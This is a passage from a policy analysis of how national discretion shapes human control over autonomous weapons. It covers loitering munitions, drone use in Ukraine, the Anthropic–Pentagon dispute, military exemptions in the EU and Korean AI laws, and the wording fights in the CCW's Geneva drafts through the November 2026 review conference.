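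The earliest loitering munitions were large and targeted radars. Since the early 2010s, manufacturers have moved towards small ones that infantry can carry, and they market several for fighting in cities. Fourteen of the 24 systems can carry a fragmentation warhead designed for use against people. Manufacturers or others have described at least eight as having some form of target-recognition software, and Bode and Watts think many could find and strike a target without further human help. If so, a government can quickly change the setting and the order that determine whether an operator approves each strike.

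The case of the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, shows how little outsiders can find out about how an autonomous weapon was used. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces allied to Libya's government had used drones against retreating troops the year before. It called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon that its users had programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say outright that the drone had been in its autonomous mode or that it had killed anyone, and nobody has settled either point since. Many newspapers nevertheless described the episode as the first autonomous attack on people.

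Before the panel's report, the manufacturer, STM, advertised the Kargu-2 as an "autonomous" attack drone. Afterwards it dropped the word and stressed that an operator carries out every strike. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed only its description of the drone, not the drone's abilities. Public disapproval evidently led the company to change its marketing without any treaty. Only STM and its customers know whether it also changed the weapon or how anyone used it.

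### China, Russia and the United States

Bode and colleagues compared what China, Russia and the United States said in Geneva with their military plans and weapons programmes. China has proposed a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but they found no published Chinese law or other measure imposing one at home. Chinese loitering munitions can reportedly identify and locate targets. Russia wanted to keep existing weapons out of the talks, but cited experience with them as evidence that autonomy makes attacks more precise. The United States had a public directive on autonomous weapons and spent more than anyone else on the technologies behind them.

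The three governments disagreed about rules, but all were moving towards weapons that need less human involvement. National discretion permitted this but may not have caused it, since rivalry among the three would encourage the same shift. The comparison also covers only policies and programmes, so it provides little evidence of what operators do in an attack.

The researchers described the Geneva talks as stalled in early 2023 and thought these practices had damaged the prospects for regulation. The expert group's September 2026 report shows that some agreement was still possible despite them.

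### Drones in Ukraine

Russia argues in Geneva that well-designed autonomous weapons can improve compliance with humanitarian law because they are more precise than people and don't get tired or stressed. Gerald Mako describes this position in an article for the Lieber Institute and compares it with the war in Ukraine. He reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120% more casualties than in 2024.

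The increase is alarming, but Mako doesn't divide the total between the two armies. The number of drones in use probably also rose a great deal, so a higher total doesn't necessarily mean that each flight became more dangerous to civilians. The figures also don't test Russia's claim about autonomous weapons very directly, because people were flying many of the drones.

Mako's own example shows that jamming doesn't always force an army to give up human control. Since mid-2025 Russian forces have used first-person-view drones that a pilot steers by live video through a fibre-optic cable. These drones first struck the outskirts of Kharkiv in late February 2026. The enemy can't jam the cable, so the pilot keeps control and can call off the attack, but the drone can fly only as far as the cable reaches.

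According to Mako, Russian forces have used these drones to hunt civilians deliberately, in what people have called a "human safari". The way the drones are operated would meet almost any proposed standard of human control, because the operator sees the target, chooses it and can break off the attack. This control enables a soldier to spare civilians, but also to pursue and kill them.

Mako concludes that Russia's semi-autonomous and AI-assisted weapons are more likely to weaken compliance than to strengthen it, particularly without strong international governance and standards of meaningful human control. The evidence doesn't support the claim about standards. The law already forbids attacks on civilians, and an army that ignored that rule was unlikely to stop because of a further rule on human control, which it was already obeying.

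The war in Ukraine counts heavily against trusting states to regulate themselves. Russia argues that a state which recognises humanitarian law, reviews its weapons and punishes offenders can be left to choose its own forms of control, and it says it does all three. If its forces still attack civilians on purpose, other governments have very little reason to rely on those assurances, whatever the technology. Mako thinks Ukraine has used AI tools with more restraint, although it has no international benchmark to meet either. He offers little systematic data for that comparison, but if he is right, an army's orders and discipline matter more here than whether a standard exists.

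Human control might still help establish responsibility after a strike, because a pilot who watched a bus on video until the moment of impact can hardly blame the software for mistaking it for a troop carrier. This is a reason to keep people closely involved, but only if a court can try the pilot.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, tried to hold the US armed forces to limits they had not chosen. It had loosened its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive on 24 February and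 gave the company until the 27th to accept. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a product from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic challenged two parallel designations in two courts, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin called one of them "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She blocked it on 27 August, ruling that it violated the company's freedom of speech and right to a hearing. But she accepted that the military should have wide latitude to choose its suppliers, according to press reports quoted in CDR Salamander (2026), *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of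 War*.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing functions the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The practical effect was already large by then, since in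 September the department had expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

The cases were about how the government may treat a supplier that disagrees with it. On the grounds reported, neither court decided how much human control a weapon needs.

The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that the government, rather than a software company, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a government but not the head of a company, and an army can't plan around a tool whose maker might restrict it during a war. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to resist an international benchmark, because the government would help negotiate the benchmark and could refuse to join it.

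### A contract that refers back to the department

OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, agreed to different terms with the department. The contract reportedly says the department will not use OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

OpenAI's reported wording resembles Anthropic's ban but works very differently. Suppose the department wants a model to assign targets to a group of armed drones, with nobody approving the individual strikes. A flat ban on lethal autonomous warfare would forbid this, whereas OpenAI's reported wording would forbid it only if a rule required human control in that situation.

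International law contains no separate duty of human control, so any such duty must come from domestic law or the department's own policy, chiefly Directive 3000.09. The company has promised to respect the directive's standard of "appropriate" judgement, which the department interprets. If officials decide that a commander's judgement in launching the drones was appropriate, the policy requires no further human control, and the contract's restriction doesn't apply.

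Unless the contract refers to the policy as it stood at signing, a looser directive would also loosen the contract without any change to its wording. Even a fixed reference would preserve only a standard that the department wrote for itself.

"Any lawful use" has the same effect more directly. Where the law doesn't address human control, a promise to follow the law adds no requirement for it. In both cases the national standard applies, and a supplier has no independent standard to cite if it thinks human control has become too weak. If the United States had accepted an international benchmark, the same contract language would mean more, because "law" would include a rule that the department couldn't rewrite alone.

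Companies are unlikely to fill the gap themselves. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, in 2018 after employees protested, but Bode and colleagues found that such protests did not fundamentally disrupt the military's work with the technology industry. A supplier's refusal mostly changes who gets the contract, as long as another capable supplier accepts the government's terms.

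### No comparison group

Researchers cannot test whether national discretion weakens human control by comparing armies under a binding benchmark with similar armies that aren't, because no such general benchmark exists for autonomous weapons. A treaty would only partly solve this problem, since the first governments to join would probably be the ones that were already careful.

The causes of the trends that Bode and Watts describe are hard to identify without a comparison. Air defence crews have less time to decide largely because missiles have become faster. A sensible benchmark would have allowed ships to defend themselves against those missiles, so crews might have had just as little time under a treaty. A benchmark could more plausibly have changed the move towards small loitering munitions for use against people, because militaries had more freedom to choose otherwise.

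The accident studies have a different weakness. Bode and Watts chose cases in which air defences had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. This is a reasonable way to learn how control fails, but it can't show how often. Estimating that would also require knowing how many times crews identified an aircraft correctly, including the unreported occasions when they held fire.

Much of the other evidence comes from arms companies, which have a reason to exaggerate autonomy to customers and play it down to critics, as STM's brochures suggest. Bode and Watts describe their air defence catalogue as indicative, not definitive, and they admit that rules of engagement are mostly secret, so operators may seldom use a weapon's automatic mode. They also support a treaty, and published their two studies with the campaign groups Drone Wars UK and Article 36. This doesn't make their facts wrong, but a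 researcher who favoured national discretion might have given more weight to the widespread use of operator approval.

Governments could supply better evidence. An army that uses target-recognition software could record how often operators reject the software's suggestions, how long they take to decide, and how often they are right. If the Pentagon loosens its directive, it could compare those figures before and after the change. If the rejection rate fell almost to zero while the software's error rate stayed the same, that would strongly suggest that operators had stopped checking its suggestions.

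## Military exemptions and voluntary declarations

Governments have also written national discretion into laws and agreements outside the CCW. Some governments, including Austria's, want a common standard in Geneva for weapons that their own AI laws exempt. Critics have noticed these exemptions, and on 1 September 2026, during the expert group's last session, two civil society groups held a side event comparing the EU and South Korean AI laws. Its title, as listed by UNODA, referred to "security exceptions" and a "retreat from 'meaningful'".

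### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems sold or used in the Union. Under paragraph 3 of the 2024 wording, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law or affect member states' powers over national security. The paragraph also excludes any system sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever carries out the activity, so the exclusion covers a private contractor working for an army as well as the army itself.

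The exclusion depends on what a system is for, not how it works. Suppose a company sells software that recognises vehicles. If a city uses it to manage traffic, the software can count as high-risk under the act. The rules for high-risk systems, once they apply, require that a person can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. If an army installs the same software in a loitering munition, the act imposes no requirements. If the police later borrow the army's version, the act applies again, because the preamble brings a military system back within the law when someone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily (DATUREX, *Recital 24*).

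The EU's civilian rule is relevant to the claim that no common standard of human control can fit every case, because it requires oversight to match a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It covers systems as different as exam-marking software and border-control tools. EU lawmakers evidently thought that a standard binding everyone could vary with context, though weapons may be harder to regulate.

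No EU body has to certify that a system's purpose is military, so in practice a government makes that claim first, though its claim may not be final. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that a member state does not escape EU law merely by citing national security. IViR's *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that the act's exclusion contravenes such case law and that a future ruling could bring the act into line.

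The legal basis is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The article divides power between the Union and its members, so it differs from the sovereignty objection it resembles. It doesn't limit what a member may promise other countries. Finland, for example, decided for itself both to join the landmine treaty and later to leave it. For military uses, EU lawmakers also reasoned that defence policy is subject to public international law, which is "the more appropriate legal framework" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*).

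### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024 that treats national security and national defence differently. A party "is not required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but it may choose to. National defence falls outside the convention altogether. According to the explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024), the drafters took the defence exclusion from the organisation's own Statute, which keeps defence out of its remit.

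Each party makes the first judgement about what its security requires. But the explanatory report, which is a guide rather than an authoritative interpretation, reads the security exemption narrowly. Under this reading, the convention covers ordinary policing unless national security is at stake, and it covers the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses. Human rights treaties still apply to exempt activities, so a measure that interferes with someone's rights must have a legal basis and be necessary and proportionate. In countries that are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights, people can bring complaints to the European Court of Human Rights.

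On defence, the report adds only that the exemption does not place military AI beyond international law. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the security provision a "blanket exemption". The term fairly describes the convention's own duties, which a party can choose not to apply to its security services, but much other law still applies.

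Where the convention does apply, the drafters treated human rights law much as Israel treats the law on attacks, leaving parties free to choose their "ways and means" provided the result conforms to their obligations. But they also created a follow-up mechanism to make implementation effective, rather than leave each party as the only judge of its results. The United States and Israel both took part in the negotiations as observers.

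### South Korea's framework act

South Korea's general AI law took effect on 22 January 2026, according to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Article 4 excludes AI that serves only national defence or security "as specified by the Presidential Decree", according to a summary from the Taiwanese university NYCU. The executive therefore defines the exemption by decree.

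English summaries word the exemption differently. NYCU describes systems "developed or used" solely for defence or security, while Chambers' *A New Era for AI* has "developed and used". If an army buys a commercial model, the first wording could exempt it, but the second might not, because the developer built it for civilians.

The exemption lifts the act's duties but not South Korea's international obligations. As a party to Additional Protocol I, the country must still conduct legal reviews of weapons and obey the rules on attack. Even so, the exemption was among the most disputed parts of the law in South Korea, according to a civil society report from APC (2025).

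### The Political Declaration and its two versions

In February 2023 the United States published non-binding guidelines for military AI, and by November it had revised them into the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The November version is less demanding in several places than the first, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* preserves.

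| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in decisions to use them | No provision |
| Auditing | Auditable methods, data and design | Auditable by the state's own "relevant defense personnel" |
| National principles | Adopt, publish and implement them | Adopt and implement the declaration's principles |

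The later text still calls for a "responsible human chain of command and control" and for training that lets people make "context-informed judgments". It also commits endorsing states to release "appropriate information" about what they have done. But each state decides what is appropriate, and the text sets no level of human control that another government could accuse a state of failing to meet.

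In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), Shawn Steene and Chris Jenks wrote that the declaration adds no obligations under international law and that its auditing provision does not require a state to let outsiders examine anything. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, had helped to develop the declaration, and Jenks was an army legal adviser.

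The weaker text attracted support. The United States had announced no endorsements by October 2023. It announced 32 on 1 November, and the number reached 47 later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023). Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) puts the total at 54 by March 2024. The deletions may have won the endorsements, or Washington may simply have needed several months of diplomacy.

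Austria agreed to help chair one of the three working groups planned at that March meeting, so at least one leading supporter of a treaty saw no conflict between the two routes. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that the work stopped after the change of administration in 2025.

### Three summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Each summit produced a non-binding document.

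| Summit | Human involvement | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Human oversight | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Appropriate human involvement, including in nuclear decisions | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Involvement "appropriate" to the context, function and risks | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

The first document invited states to develop national frameworks, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. Brazil, India, Israel and South Africa did not endorse the document, and the organisers had not invited Russia. Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs later summarised the Seoul text as outlining "meaningful human control", which is stronger than the language in the text.

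REAIM (2026) asks that decision-support systems "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", but does not use the phrase "human control". States are to review weapons under their international obligations and "relevant national laws and procedures", and to share information about oversight "where consistent with national security".

Some of its other recommendations could eventually help outsiders. It recommends that states keep audit trails, tie each system to the uses they have tested it for, and consider digital forensics for investigations after an operation. If a munition hit a bus, such records might show what the commander knew and whether anyone had tested the weapon against civilian traffic, but the document doesn't recommend that states show them to anyone abroad.

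### Who declined in 2026, and why

Thirty-five of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the document on the day. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) counted 40 endorsements three weeks later, and the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45. The list includes Türkiye and Pakistan but not the United States or China, neither of which seems to have published a reason.

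The closest thing to an American explanation is a statement from a few months earlier about a different text. In autumn 2025, a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution on military AI by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The United States voted against it, after supporting a similar resolution in 2024. It said in its *Explanation of vote* that any attempt to settle AI's future through the UN would be a "gross violation of national sovereignty".

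The United States has used the word that Russia leaves out of its papers, but its complaint was about the UN, and the same statement welcomed talks with other countries "outside the UN". REAIM is outside the UN, so this objection can't by itself explain why the United States didn't endorse the 2026 text. Just Security points to a broader loss of interest in international norms under the Trump administration, which fits the facts better.

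China's reason for declining the Seoul document doesn't explain its decision not to join the 2026 declaration either. Just Security reports that China declined the Seoul document mainly because of its passage on human involvement in nuclear decisions. The 2026 document has no such passage. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that China's delegation promoted "human-centered military artificial intelligence" at the summit.

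In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn, several delegates said that tension between the United States and Europe had made countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting tighter restrictions than their adversaries.

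### Do these texts concede the objection?

European and Korean lawmakers left the armed forces out of their binding rules for AI. When governments did write about military AI, they chose non-binding texts and used the word "appropriate" instead of setting a standard. A defender of national discretion could say this practice suggests that these governments too want to judge their own control of weapons.

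The exemptions support the sovereignty objection less than the declarations do. A state that exempts its army from a product-safety law has not claimed to be the final judge of its army's conduct, and the EU and the Council of Europe both noted that international law still applies. It makes sense to leave civilian uses to regulation and military uses to humanitarian law, but humanitarian law does not yet contain a separate duty of human control. That gap is a reason to negotiate a benchmark in Geneva.

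The declarations come closer to a concession, since their voluntary form suits the view that existing law is enough. The American Society of International Law note makes this point about the US approach. It also quotes an official of Stop Killer Robots who called the first version of the Political Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". Supporters saw it as a first step towards stronger norms. Dutch diplomats made a similar case for moving gradually when they presented the 2025 resolution. According to the United Nations transcript, they said that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still developing national approaches.

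The evidence for the gradual approach is mixed so far. After the Seoul summit, its hosts took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where far more states voted for their resolutions than had endorsed any summit document. The resolutions led to reports and informal talks but no rule on human control. The summits also lost both leading military AI powers, and a new American president could drop his predecessor's initiative without breaking any obligation. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, want middle powers to continue anyway because the summits can help armies learn safe practices from one another, which would be useful even if no treaty followed.

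### Are European governments inconsistent?

European governments face the charge of refusing EU supervision of their own military AI while asking Russia to accept an international standard. They answer, in the AI Act's preamble, that international law is the better place for rules on warfare. This is a good answer for a government like Austria's, which has asked for such rules and wants the same limit for its own forces as for Russia's. Such a government could reject supervision by the European Commission, backed by fines and an EU court, and still accept a much lighter protocol among states.

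Deferring to humanitarian law is a weaker justification for the breadth of the exclusion. If IViR is right about the case law, EU lawmakers exempted more than the treaties required. They also exempted national security work in peacetime, when human rights law still applies but humanitarian law generally doesn't, so deferring to humanitarian law can't justify that part of the exemption.

European governments also do not act as one bloc. Of the EU's 27 members, 22 are on Spain's list for the 2026 summit document. The other five are Slovakia and four countries that have just left the landmine treaty: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. A government would deserve the charge of inconsistency if it invoked international law to keep the EU from regulating military AI and then opposed any new international rule on human control, or if it supported a protocol in Geneva but insisted on a national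 security exemption inside it.

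## How the objection has shaped the Geneva texts

In Geneva, governments defend their discretion over human control mainly by changing a draft's wording. The expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, led work on a "rolling text" from 2024 and revised it as delegations commented. A state that wants to decide for itself whether its control is sufficient can gain a lot by changing "must" to "should" or moving the word "human".

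### The drafts up to December 2025

Reaching Critical Will's list of conference papers includes drafts dated 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025. Their compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", let the required control vary with the weapon and its surroundings. But the May draft also restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, as the ICRC later pointed out. A government could decide how closely to supervise such a weapon, but it could not use it to attack a bus that soldiers were using.

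In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Automated Decision Research. The countries also submitted their statement to the annual meeting of the CCW's parties that November, where it had little chance of being debated. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* describes how the parties cut the three-day meeting to one day, skipped the general debate, made the necessary administrative decisions and finished in 31 minutes.

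The next version came out on 18 December 2025 as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), "GGE on LAWS" being the official abbreviation for the expert group. It stated that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to comply with international law, and that states "should ensure" it through five measures, among others:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
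- effects that users can adequately anticipate and control, with limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- no significant changes by the system to its own mission parameters without human intervention
- timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation
- a defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects"

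In a variation on the earlier hypothetical, the commander sends a munition over 400 square kilometres for six hours without a radio link. The munition has a time limit and a perimeter. If it destroys itself when the time runs out, the "and/or" wording means it does not also need a link. A critic's best argument would be that nobody can "adequately" anticipate what it will hit among 1,200 civilian vehicles. This argument is stronger than any available under the 2019 Guiding Principles, which did not mention duration or area. But the measures contain no numbers, and "should" makes them recommendations, so the commander's government could answer that it had found its own estimate adequate.

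A separate paragraph prohibited the use of weapons whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited", but the sentence ends with "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use". The prohibition therefore sets no benchmark beyond existing law, so a government that thinks the law requires little here would give up little by accepting it.

The December text went some way towards a common list of control measures, but it also left each state to judge whether it had applied them strictly enough. States would review their own weapons and investigate incidents through "effective internal mechanisms". No provision entitled one government to ask another for anything. States would exchange review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy, which is nearly what Russia had offered in 2024.

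The text opened with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so every paragraph remained open to objection until the last day.

### "Good faith human judgement and care"

The group met again from 2 to 6 March 2026. During the debate on a revised version of the control provisions, the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

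The American phrase would have changed what a critic has to prove. Whether people control a weapon depends partly on facts that outsiders can sometimes discover after a strike, such as how long the weapon searches and whether anyone can stop it. Good faith depends on what the commander believed, and the evidence for that is mostly in the attacker's records. The commander of the six-hour search, for example, might honestly have believed that the munition would find a tank before a bus.

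"Care" is more demanding, because lawyers can ask what a careful commander would have done. The United States had already said that diligence depends partly on how well a weapon should perform and what alternatives are available. The proposal therefore had some substance, but it set no requirements for the weapon itself.

Many delegations rejected the phrase as too weak to protect civilians or uphold the law. Some opponents of "human control" argued that existing humanitarian law does not contain the term. Pakistan replied that this was the wrong test, and that the group should ask whether its safeguards were fit for the problems of this century. Belgium warned against deleting paragraph after paragraph in a "consensus spree".

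Varella sees the American refusal in the context of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had become public a few weeks earlier. The dispute probably explains little of the refusal, because the United States had already objected to the compromise wording in May 2025, long before the dispute began.

Support for negotiating on the basis of the rolling text grew during the week from just over 40 states to more than 70, after a group of African states and others joined the call. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the CCW among them, slightly more than half of the 128. Russia and the United States still argued that existing law was enough, according to a Reuters report carried by bdnews24 (2026). In den Bosch told Reuters that if states waited, "we will be overtaken by technological developments".

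### The July draft

UNODA lists a further rolling text of 5 June and a draft report of 7 July. The July draft still required human judgement and control, so the American phrase had not displaced the older one. In its August paper, the ICRC considered the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty.

However, the restriction to objects that are military by nature was gone. The December version had already loosened it slightly by using the less exact term "military objects", although the ICRC treated the two as the same restriction. Without the restriction, each state could again decide for itself about targets such as the soldiers' bus. The ICRC wanted the July draft to restore it and to ban autonomous weapons that target people. It thought that without such additions the text would do little more than restate existing law.

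The July draft also took away some discretion. It required the functions that identify, select and attack targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and it required traceability and explainability. None of these four terms had appeared in the December text, and Russia had objected to all four by name in 2025. The requirements apply before anyone uses the weapon, so another government could say that it fell short if, for example, its manufacturer could not explain why the software confused delivery vans with troop carriers.

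### Moving the word "human"

At the final session, from 31 August to 4 September, the chair suggested replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". In the new order, "human" describes only judgement, when before it could also describe control.

In the debate, recorded in an automatic transcript by the United Nations (2026), Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that people must control a system continuously while it operates. Israel held that people can exercise judgement through the system's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Britain also supported the change, arguing that human control is only one of the kinds of control that keep a weapon within the law, and that human judgement is what states must preserve.

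Portugal objected that control must be inherently human. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for "human" to be attached to both terms. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because it thought the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise the control.

Britain is right that a geographical fence in a munition's software controls the munition, but people decide where to put the fence, so the fence alone is no reason to drop "human". The new wording also suits Russia, whose 2024 submission had allowed for an "upper-level control system" in place of a human operator. If one machine supervises another, a government can claim "control" more easily than "human control".

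#### Acting on a judgement

Another proposed addition would have restricted states much more. It would have required people to remain able to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". A munition with no radio link could hardly have met this requirement, since a commander who learns after launch that a bus has stopped beside the target can do nothing about it.

Singapore said that the wording seemed to imply constant human control and so contradicted the idea of autonomy. It gave the example of an air defence system facing missiles only seconds away, when nobody could intervene meaningfully. The objection is fair if the wording means stopping each shot, but it could also mean being able to switch the system off when an airliner enters the area, which air defence crews can often do. Better drafting could have separated the two meanings, and Singapore offered to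 work on alternatives.

The ICRC took a position between the two. It said that existing humanitarian law does not necessarily demand direct human control over a weapon, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. If most governments accepted that reading, they could have a standard for individual attacks without requiring a live link to every weapon.

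#### Measures or options

Delegations also disagreed about whether the listed measures were requirements. The ICRC argued that all of them are necessary, even though the details vary, and pointed out that they set no thresholds for area or time. It said the measures were already a minimum and would become meaningless if states treated them as optional. Bangladesh worried that expressions such as "can limit" and "taking into account" would make the safeguards optional.

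Canada disagreed, saying that the measures should depend on context so that states could respond to their own circumstances, and that they were not existing or cumulative obligations. Canada supported the phrase "human judgement and control" and does not reject the idea of human control, so its statement shows that the wish for discretion over *how* to control a weapon extends well beyond Russia and the United States. The American delegation was stricter than Canada on this point, because it considered three of the measures always necessary.

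States also disagreed about which law the paragraph on use should mention. The draft referred to "applicable international law, in particular IHL". Israel wanted it to mention only international humanitarian law (IHL), and objected that the broader phrase would import obligations from other fields. Bangladesh and Panama wanted to keep the broader phrase because other law, including human rights law, can also apply. The choice affects who may judge a state's conduct, because humanitarian law has few standing courts, while people in many countries can take human rights complaints to an international court or committee. The ICRC had warned in August that police forces might acquire autonomous weapons designed to target people, and human rights law is much stricter about killing by the police.

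### The report of 4 September 2026

By the final session the drafts had lost several things that the December text contained:

- the restriction of targets to military objects
- the reference to limiting how many engagements a weapon can undertake on its own
- the word "realistic" in the provision on testing by simulation, which one delegation asked to reinsert, according to a United Nations transcript
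- the word "human" as a description of both judgement and control

The loss of "number of engagements" is serious because a limit on time and area does not determine how many munitions a commander may launch. The ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt wanted the reference restored, and the ICRC said it gave useful, concrete guidance on what the scale of an operation means.

The group adopted its report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus on 4 September. AFP, in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), emphasised the agreed definition and described the text as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), judged that the report did not fully reflect the progress made but was good enough to start negotiations. Løvold, who writes for a newsletter published by Lex International,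 a pro-treaty advocacy group, called the report "heavily watered-down" and blamed the United States and Russia.

Sari's EJIL: Talk! article on the agreed definition is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", and the same question applies to the language on control. Greece could accept "control and human judgement" because it took "control" to mean human control, while Britain liked the phrase because it left room for some control that was not human. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the words set no new legal standard. If another government later accused one of these three of exercising too little control, the two governments would disagree about what the text committed them to.

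The objectors did not get everything they wanted, since the report they accepted still calls for control and human judgement. States now share that principle but can interpret it in different ways, which roughly matches the weak form of the sovereignty objection.

### Five days in November

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. The conference had to decide whether to start treaty negotiations based on it.

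On 22 October, fifty states, including France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, jointly called for a strict negotiating mandate. Britain did not back the statement. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, the Ireland-led group proposed 25 days of negotiation over three sessions in 2027, with a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also formally proposed launching negotiations, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

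The *Guardian* described the United States as largely in favour of leaving individual states to impose controls in line with humanitarian law. This is close to Russia's formula and quite far from the American complaint of May 2025 that a standard of control would vary from state to state. But the *Guardian* was paraphrasing, so the American position may have changed less than this suggests. *Jurist* reports that during the conference the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons.

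The procedural objections began before any discussion of substance. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reported that diplomats expected Russia to challenge the practice of letting observers such as the European Union speak. Russia then blocked the agenda on the first day, which left less time to debate a mandate, although who may speak has nothing to do with how much control a weapon needs.

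The proposed mandate shrank during the last two days. Løvold followed the changes partly through corridor conversations because the later meetings were closed.

| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
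| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

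By Thursday, delegates had also added a heavily qualified sentence to the mandate for making law, under which the new text would mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". This reflects the claim that existing law is enough.

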